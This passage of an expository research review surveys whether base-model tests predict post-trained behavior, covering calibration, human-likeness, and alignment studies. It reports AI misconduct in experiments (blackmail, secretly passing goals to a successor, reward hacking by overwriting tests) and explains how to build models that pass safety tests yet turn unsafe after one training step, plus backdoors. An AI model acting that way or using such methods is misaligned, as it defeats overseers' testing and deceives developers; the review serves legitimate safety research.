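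OpenAI's GPT-4 report drew attention in 2023 to the loss of calibration in post-training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training still causes it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured this loss in six pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with the post-trained versions answering in their normal chat format.

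| Model | Accuracy (%), base → post-trained | Calibration error (points), base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 |

On average, the calibration error rose by 15.8 points, with post-training accounting for 13.1 and the chat format for the rest. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied the same answer.

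Across the six model pairs in the table, accuracy before and after post-training correlates at 0.99, while calibration error correlates at only 0.21. Six pairs are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely, but a developer who chose Qwen3 4B because it was the best-calibrated small base model would have ended up with a worse-calibrated assistant than one who chose Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the lost calibration seems recoverable from the model's internal state. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirmed on OLMo 2 that each post-training stage they tested left the model worse calibrated than its base. They then trained a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal state to the base model's state on the same text, and computed confidence from the mapped state. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced calibration error from 17.3 to 3.9 points on one set of trivia questions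 and from 45.3 to 24.9 on a harder set. A linear map can only rearrange information already in the state, so the post-trained model must have kept much of what it needs to judge its own uncertainty.

Developers can also train for calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward models for stating confidence that matches their accuracy, so the usual decline in calibration after post-training reflects what most training rewards.

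### Predicting human behavior

Some researchers use language models in place of people in experiments, which requires a model to reproduce human mistakes as well as correct answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset to test this, called Psych-201, with transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments covering 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is a real word. The model is given the transcript up to a response, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to the key the person pressed. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over responses, so lower is better. A probability of 80% scores 0.22 and one of 40% scores 0.92.

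In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The researchers express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These are small effects, since by convention even 0.2 counts as small. But the gap for instruction-tuned models widened with each generation of Qwen:

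| Generation | Average gap (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so a test of base models alone would overstate the progress of the assistants built on them.

Overconfidence would worsen this score even if a model still ranked the possible responses correctly. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models were also less accurate at picking the response people gave. Further training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's responses on new tasks better than before fine-tuning (d = 0.28).

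In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But in single-round games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and post-trained models also better predicted choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions toward what people should do in theory. That works for simple choices but fails once players start to retaliate or build trust.

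Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found a decline in every type of experiment, including risky choices. Part of the disagreement may come from the metrics, because the Psych-201 score penalizes overconfidence and the correlations Shapira and colleagues used do not.

### Safety after reasoning training and distillation

Post-training can also weaken safety that an earlier stage added. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families on five sets of harmful requests. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning were generally easier to mislead than general-purpose versions built from the same base. Distillation (here, SFT on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1) usually lowered safety too. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 70B's rate of harmful responses to one set of adversarial prompts rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. However,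 the three safest of the 32 models were all reasoning models.

The scoring accounts for some of the difference. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the written reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content. On ordinary harmful requests, four models that can work with or without written reasoning averaged 16.3% unsafe responses with it and 9.3% without. The rate with reasoning was 10.8% when only the final answers were counted.

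This comparison is observational, because the researchers did not control how developers trained the models. The families differ in their data, methods and attention to safety, and Li and colleagues call these "not directly comparable". A difference between families therefore can't show what post-training caused. Comparing one model before and after distillation is more informative, but distillation changes several things at once. The new data may have weakened safety by training the model to reason or by including too few refusals. To find out which, a developer could distill two copies of the same model, adding safety examples for only one.

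### Which upstream scores should survive

Upstream scores that measure what a model has stored should survive post-training better than those that measure how it usually responds. The first kind includes tests of factual knowledge and measurements of where facts are stored or how the model represents truth. The second includes refusal rates, tone and stated confidence, which post-training changes deliberately or as a side effect.

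Post-training only partly overwrites stereotypes in word probabilities. Instruction tuning lowered the average bias in Mistral and Falcon but left occupations ranked in the same order of bias. A base model's scores may therefore show which occupations to check in the finished assistant, but not how often its answers will be biased.

For social bias, this is partly an inference, because Du and colleagues traced simple facts, truthfulness and refusals but did not examine stereotypes. A stored stereotype could also survive but affect few answers, if post-training has taught the model to respond without drawing on it. Researchers could test this directly with Olmo 3's published checkpoints by measuring the same stereotypes in the model's representations, word probabilities and answers after every stage, and seeing where the three begin to diverge.

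## Whether alignment and misalignment learned in pretraining persist

Pretraining text includes much writing about AI, from research on deceptive models to novels in which machines turn on their makers. A model may learn from it how AI systems usually behave, and then behave that way once developers put it in the role of an assistant. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If such tendencies begin in pretraining, a test of the base model might reveal them early. But the test would help predict the finished assistant's behavior only if the differences it found between base models persisted through post-training.

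### Four models with different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on roughly 550 billion tokens each. The models were designed to differ only in their text about AI. The unfiltered model used ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents containing AI-related terms, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The other two models used the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI chooses a harmful action in the misalignment-text model's documents and a good one in the alignment-text model's.

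The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and for each of these questions the researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind describing similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect generalizes. The researchers asked every question in four wordings, with the answers in both orders.

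They then post-trained all four models with the same SFT and DPO, closely following the Olmo 3 recipe but without reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. The post-trained models had a system prompt calling them "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Model | Article questions, base | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, base | Textbook questions, post-trained |
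|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Misalignment text | 50.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Alignment text | 9.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The alignment text had by far the largest effect, which lasted and extended to the textbook questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, even though the alignment-text model was still trained on all the ordinary writing about dangerous machines.

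The unfiltered model's scores are harder to interpret because it had the strongest tendency to choose answers by position. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. Part of the unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect the position of the answers rather than their content. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so their error margins account for variation in question wording but not variation between seeds.

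Two published models trained without the added documents, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, chose the misaligned action on 7.7% and 13.3% of the article questions, respectively, when given the same system prompt. Ordinary training can evidently produce scores as low as the alignment-text model's. The experiment shows that pretraining text can affect a post-trained model's behavior, but a model with stronger post-training might benefit much less from it.

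### Why the order of two models reversed

Before post-training, the misalignment-text model chose the misaligned action on the article questions 6 percentage points more often than the unfiltered model, but afterward it did so 13 points less often. The reversal also appeared without a system prompt, with rates of 27% for the misalignment-text model and 35% for the unfiltered one. A developer who discarded the misalignment-text model because of its base score would have kept the model that became the more misaligned assistant.

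Tice and colleagues also trained versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only late, either during midtraining or in a short run after it. Post-training reduced the misalignment of these versions, but they remained more misaligned than the unfiltered model.

One way to compare the cases is to write the final score as

score after = score before × (1 − r),

where r is the share that post-training removes. The base test measures only the first factor. The figures below are for the article questions.

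| Model | Before | After | Share removed (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 33.5 | 25% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 | 59% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67.2 | 42.3 | 37% |
| Misalignment text after midtraining | 73.5 | 42.6 | 42% |

Post-training removed a larger share of the misaligned choices from all three models trained on misalignment text than from the unfiltered model. Only the model trained on this text throughout improved enough to make up for its higher starting rate. That model was also trained on about ten times as much of it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. Some of the change may have begun before post-training, since that model's misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining even though the share of misalignment documents stayed the same. The researchers could not explain this drop.

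Despite the reversal, the base scores were still useful for identifying a training mixture with a very large effect, but not for ranking mixtures that were already close. Across all eleven models that Tice and colleagues trained this way, including filtered versions with alignment text, the scores before and after post-training correlate at 0.94. Most of that correlation comes from the large gap between models with alignment text and models without it. Among the six models with alignment text, the correlation is about −0.1.

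The differences on a personality test were less durable. The base models varied in traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that variation.

### Toxic pretraining data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar reversal with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They trained each mixture with two seeds. Then they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, and used an automatic classifier to rate the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

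| Method | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model pretrained with toxic data started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after each detoxification method. DPO removed 6% of the clean model's toxicity and 45% of the other model's. Toxicity after DPO was lowest with 15% toxic data and rose again at 20%.

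Steering means shifting the model's internal state away from a concept while it writes, and it shows how the effect might work. A model represents more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

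where each v is a direction of length 1. Moving the internal state by an amount α against the toxicity direction v also moves it by α(u · v) against another concept's direction u. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity takes 0.8 units of the other concept with it. At a cosine of 0.2, it takes only 0.2 units, so a developer can suppress toxicity more strongly without damaging the rest of the model.

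In tiny networks trained on artificial sequences, the rarest patterns were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average when the pretraining data included 25% toxic text.

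Tice and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain their reversal. A model trained on many examples of misaligned AI might represent misalignment more distinctly, which would give post-training a clearer target. Their filtered model fits this idea, since it was trained on the fewest such examples and post-training removed only 10% of its misaligned choices. But they did not measure how any of the models represented misalignment, so the explanation is untested for their models.

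### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After standard pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

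The copies ranked as expected on the two-choice questions, with the alignment copy best and the misalignment copy worst. All three chose the aligned action much more often than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. The seven chat tests included tests of blackmail, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, and compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior. The alignment and misalignment copies scored about the same on five of the seven. The alignment copy did better on blackmail, and the misalignment copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

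On every chat test, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the copy trained without them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of what the AI in them chose to do. The comparison can't establish this, because the copy trained without the documents had no extra training. Adding a copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject would show whether the topic mattered.

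### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments differed in nearly every respect that might matter:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the documents | Throughout pretraining, or only late | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or about 500 million when late | About 340 million tokens |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
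| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | Reasoning SFT and RL, without safety training |
| Main tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, chat and agent tasks |

The two teams' full results conflict less than their headline findings. In both experiments, models trained on alignment text made better choices than models trained on misalignment text on the questions that both teams used. The effect was missing mainly on chat and agent tests, and Tice and colleagues did not run agent tests because their models lacked the necessary skills. The documents described situations from the questions themselves, so much of the measured effect may not extend far beyond them.

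Anthropic has seen this kind of narrow improvement in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate after training on scenarios much like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in that training.

But the same research shows that training on documents can improve behavior on tests the documents do not resemble. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI characters that act according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories did not target blackmail or the other scenarios in the tests, yet misalignment on those tests fell significantly. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate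 from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

The content of the documents is therefore plausibly part of the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues argue that teaching a model the principles behind good behavior can be more effective than only showing it the behavior. Their documents describe a whole character, while those in the other two experiments mostly describe single decisions. Tice and colleagues also tried general stories about friendly AI companions and found little benefit on their questions, so fiction is not enough by itself. But their models were much smaller, and their stories did not follow Claude's constitution.

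The amount of text probably matters less. OpenAI used about two-thirds as much as the late versions in the original study, which showed a large effect. Anthropic's stories worked with far less text than either. A larger model may need more text to shift its predictions, but models with up to 110 billion parameters have responded to a similar amount in a more controlled experiment.

### How conflicting examples override midtraining

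In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher either follows a charter, choosing crews by qualifications and whose turn it is, regardless of price, or chooses the cheapest crews. The researchers midtrained copies of the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents describing one kind of dispatcher or the other. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both kinds of dispatcher would make the same choice.

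The researchers then tested the copies on cases where the motives conflicted. The copy midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The midtraining documents determined what each copy learned from ambiguous examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect for values more generally. Identical alignment fine-tuning produced different values in models midtrained on different documents.

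Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favored the opposite motive. After this change, the charter copy followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

A simplified calculation shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the charter is the right motive. Ambiguous examples are equally likely under both motives, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. If each conflicting example is 1.5 times as likely under the profit motive, six of them multiply the odds in favor of profit by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which makes profit the more likely motive. Neural networks do not learn exactly like this, but the share of conflicting examples can be a poor guide to their influence.

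The two charter copies were hard to tell apart in conversation. The copy with the conflicting examples retained its knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as the other copy did. Testing the model only with questions about its values would have missed a 77-point change in its behavior.

These results are also relevant to the difference between Tice and colleagues' post-training and OpenAI's. In a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, charter midtraining raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points when followed by SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. OpenAI's reinforcement learning could have weakened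 the effect of its documents in a similar way.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggests the opposite. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained base models on documents that described Claude as either prone to reward hacking or free of it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one large model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the documents that described Claude as prone to it, and fell to 3.5% with the others.

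Realistic post-training then removed most of the worst behavior, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code. Weaker effects remained in some versions, including a tendency to match users' political views. Hu and colleagues generally found more of these effects after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers than after supervised training. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which is also how Mukherjee and colleagues explain the smaller weight changes.

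The type of training algorithm therefore doesn't determine whether these tendencies persist. What the training rewards may matter more. In the dispatcher experiment, reinforcement learning without written reasoning moved all the models toward a slight preference for the cheapest crews, whatever their midtraining had been. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which did little to reward or penalize a tendency toward blackmail. To find out whether post-training caused the disagreement, researchers could take one set of midtrained checkpoints, give some copies SFT and DPO with safety examples and others OpenAI's reasoning training, and run the same chat and agent tests on all of them.

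Most conditions in the study by Baines and colleagues also used a single training seed, and the main setting was a fairly simple choice between two motives, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But ordinary post-training data come from many sources, and developers would find it hard to ensure that no examples conflict with the values they taught earlier.

### Safety training during pretraining, tested at three stages

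Developers can also include safety training in pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, turned the worst ones into requests paired with refusals, and in some versions marked harmful text with a special tag. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained on only safe text until the researchers added the rewritten material, which they did after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

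The researchers tested how the models responded to harmful requests after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on harmless math problems. With ordinary text generation, base models that received the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and models that saw only safe text were the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after the math training, when introducing the material at 20% worked best. Tests of the base models would have correctly shown that using only safe text was a poor choice, but they could not reliably show whether 20% or 60% was better.

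The best time to start introducing the material also depended on how the model generated text. In one method, the model drafts several continuations at once and drops those that seem likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. Introducing the material from the beginning gave the safest results with this method at all three stages. Developers would therefore choose a different base model depending on how they planned to generate text, even though the generation method doesn't change the weights.

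Measuring the models' representations would not have settled the choice either. A simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most easily in models that had the safety material from the start, but those were not the safest base models under ordinary generation. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total. Sam and colleagues point out that more of it did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

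In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught models to check text for safety during pretraining. They divided web documents into passages of about a hundred words and inserted a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each one. They used the same format in SFT, so the finished model regularly judged its own answer while writing it and stopped if the verdict was "Unsafe". They compared this 1.7-billion-parameter model with a model given conventional safety training and with one pretrained on filtered and rewritten data.

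All three models almost never complied with direct harmful requests, so that test could not distinguish them. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the two comparison models complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, while the model with safety verdicts complied with only 7%. Under this kind of attack, the habit of checking disappeared much faster when the researchers added the verdicts only in SFT than when the model had also learned it in pretraining.

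The 7% figure depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Li and colleagues assumed the developer would mix about 30 of its own SFT examples into the customer's data and prompt the model to start each answer with a safety check. Without these measures, compliance after harmful fine-tuning rose to 79.5%. Even fine-tuning on harmless math problems raised compliance from 0% to 20.75%. Someone who downloads the weights can skip both measures, so the result for a company's fine-tuning service would not apply to an openly released model.

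### Later fine-tuning

To test the effect of ordinary fine-tuning by a customer, Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, and the alignment-text model kept its advantage. The researchers did not see the return toward the base models' scores that they would have expected from the elasticity Ji and colleagues describe.

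Narrowly harmful training had a very different result. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned each of their four main models separately on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports, and every dataset made all four broadly misaligned. After the financial training, the alignment-text model said that if it ruled the world, it would impose absolute censorship.

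Rates of emergent misalignment varied between the models, but no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. Alignment text lowered misalignment in the base model, and the benefit lasted through SFT, DPO and harmless fine-tuning. But the alignment-text model's low scores at those stages did not predict that it would resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered model.

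## Checkpoints that test alike but respond differently to further training

A behavioral test measures a model's outputs at its current weights. It doesn't measure how those outputs shift when the weights change, and the effect of further training depends on that. Two models can give the same answer to every possible input and still change very differently when trained on the same example.

An invented model that multiplies its input by two weights shows how this can happen. In one version both weights are 1, and in the other they are 10 and 0.1, so both versions return the input unchanged. Each version then trains for one step on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1.1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight by the learning rate (0.1) times the error (0.1) times the other weight.

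| Version | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Unbalanced | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The balanced version moves slightly toward the target, while the unbalanced one overshoots it ninefold. No test of outputs could have distinguished them beforehand.

### Refusal erosion in six copies of one model

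*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) examines whether checkpoints that a developer would treat as interchangeable respond differently to further training. The researchers made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its earlier training, from one of six sources: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI governance, safety text, math, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

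All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. The DPO data rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety. If R is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, averaged over three test sets, refusal erosion is the share lost during DPO:

E = R after SFT − R after DPO

After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of the harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. DPO then lowered the web-text copy's rate by 32.2 points, to about 57%, and the safety-text copy's by 24.0 points, to about 64%. About two-thirds of the 8.2-point difference between these drops comes from one test set, the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, where the web-text copy lost 51.9 points and the safety-text copy lost 35.7.

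The six copies probably differed slightly at the start. With three seeds each, none differed significantly from the safety-text copy after SFT, but a test across all six gives an F statistic of 3.3, just above the 3.11 needed for significance. These differences can't explain the main result, because the web-text copy began with the higher refusal rate.

After DPO, the safety-text copy refused significantly more than every other copy except the one trained on synthetic educational text, whose benefit varied widely between test sets. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety-text copy probably had not simply memorized how refusals are worded.

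Refusal also held up better when the safety text came last. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. The copy that finished with safety text lost an average of 20.9 points of refusal during DPO, and the one that started with it lost 35.9. Sam and colleagues' experiments on the timing of safety data don't test this, because they varied only when the safety material began and never followed it with ordinary text.

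The safety-text copy also lost less refusal under other kinds of further training:

| Further training | Points lost, web text | Points lost, safety text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on AI-rated answers (main experiment) | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| RL on finding greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| RL on combining numbers to reach a target | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Main DPO, with Pythia 1B instead of OLMo 2 | 25.3 | 10.5 |

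In the reinforcement learning runs, the two copies learned the arithmetic about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct on the divisors), so the safety-text copy did not keep its refusals by learning less. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because the two Pythia copies already differed by almost 5 points after SFT, though the web-text copy again started higher.

The effect shrinks when the last stretch of text is a smaller share of pretraining. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens instead of 49 billion, the gap fell from 9.1 points (on a slightly different set of prompts) to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. Adding less text at the original starting point also shrank the gap, which was still clear when the added text was 0.1% of earlier training but almost disappeared at 0.01%. Olmo 3's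 midtraining was just under 2% of the tokens processed before it, which would be large enough to produce a gap by this measure. But it mixed many sources, while each of the main copies in this experiment finished on only one.

Keeping more refusals does not necessarily make a model safer. In a separate check, the safety-text copy also kept 13.5 points more of its refusals on a set of harmless or borderline prompts, a gap at least as large as on any of the harmful sets. Harmfulness ratings from a classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two copies' outputs. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, which DPO would otherwise have reduced for harmful and harmless requests alike.

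### What no test of outputs can rule out

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved a general version of the two-weight example. They start from a list O of forbidden pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that provides them. A model f is aligned if it never produces a forbidden output:

f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

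A model is robustly aligned for a set of training data V if it stays aligned after one step of gradient descent on V, whatever the size of the step. According to the theorem, for any O and V, an aligned model may not be robustly aligned, and no black-box test, which examines only the current model's outputs, can determine whether it is, even with unlimited queries.

The proof replaces the two weights with matrices. Suppose a network's last two layers multiply their input by W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix A, a developer can store A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A instead. The outputs stay exactly the same, because

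W₂A · A⁻¹W₁ = W₂W₁,

but the gradients now depend on A. Bakman and colleagues show that some choice of A makes a single step on V produce any forbidden output they pick. The more hidden units the network has, the more forbidden outputs one step can release.

The proof covers only training that uses squared error and updates just the last two layers, with no nonlinear function between them. It also requires that the training data leave some error to correct and that their internal representation overlap with that of the forbidden input. More importantly, the proof constructs a different fragile model for each dataset, with A chosen to suit that dataset and the step size. It doesn't show that a typical model is fragile, or that any single model would fail on every dataset. The result also doesn't apply when testers can train a copy of the model and test it again.

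To show that real language models can behave this way, the researchers built fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Their training objective rewarded safe answers from the current weights and unsafe answers from the weights the model would have after one step on 32 ordinary instruction examples. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Data used for the single step | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama |
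|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other examples from the same dataset | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| A different instruction dataset | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| Math problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The fragile Llama would pass an ordinary safety test and then fail after a customer's first, harmless training step. In another experiment, fragile models revealed none of the information they were supposed to have forgotten until they took the training step, after which they revealed all of it. But this happened only when the training data was fairly similar to what the builders had planned for and the step was large enough. When the researchers made the step ten times smaller, they could not build a model that passed the tests before the step and failed them afterward.

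Unlike the models in the proof, these fragile models did not match the originals exactly, so a more thorough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a builder could add any known benchmark to the part of the objective that rewards safe answers. That would defeat a published test, but not necessarily one the builder had never seen.

Planted backdoors are an older version of the same problem. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger miss it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that such behavior can persist through safety training. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) later used fine-tuning itself as the trigger, instead of a phrase in the prompt. Bakman and colleagues consider that study the closest to their own.

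### Changes that nobody planned

The fragile models and backdoors were built deliberately, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether anything so extreme arises in ordinary training. Their controls suggest that it is at least uncommon. On three sets of harmful requests, a single harmless training step never lowered the safety score of the ordinary Llama or Mistral by more than 7 points. For a developer who trusts the source of a checkpoint, the slower losses that Lu and colleagues measured are the more realistic concern.

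*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal when the data include requests that the model would initially have refused. As the model learns to answer these, it also becomes more willing to answer harmful ones. If so, the damage depends on how far the training data differ from the model's current behavior, and the same dataset could be safe for one checkpoint but harmful for a more cautious one. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many fine-tuned versions of two source models and found that changes in alignment differed widely in size and direction, even among versions of the same source model.

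A checkpoint's earlier training can also matter, even after safety training appears to have corrected its effects. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen1.5 models of three sizes the same safety training on 1,000 examples. Half of the models had first trained on harmful answers to the same prompts. After the safety training, all the models complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The researchers then trained every model on harmful answers and tracked how often it complied.

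| Model size | Harmful examples | Compliance, safety training only | Compliance, earlier harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 4 billion | 800 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 200 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

Models with the harmful history became unsafe faster. This was clearest at 4 billion parameters, where the gap was gone after 800 examples. At 7 billion, the difference after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. So in this experiment, history had a clearer effect on how quickly safety training failed than on how badly it failed in the end.

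The experiment can't show that the harmful content was responsible. The models with a harmful history had also had an extra round of training, and the later harmful examples came from the same set of 1,000 as the first ones, so these models were partly relearning answers from their earlier training. Adding a third group trained first on 1,000 harmless answers, and using new harmful examples at the end, would help separate these explanations.

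### The same training applied to a base model and its tuned version

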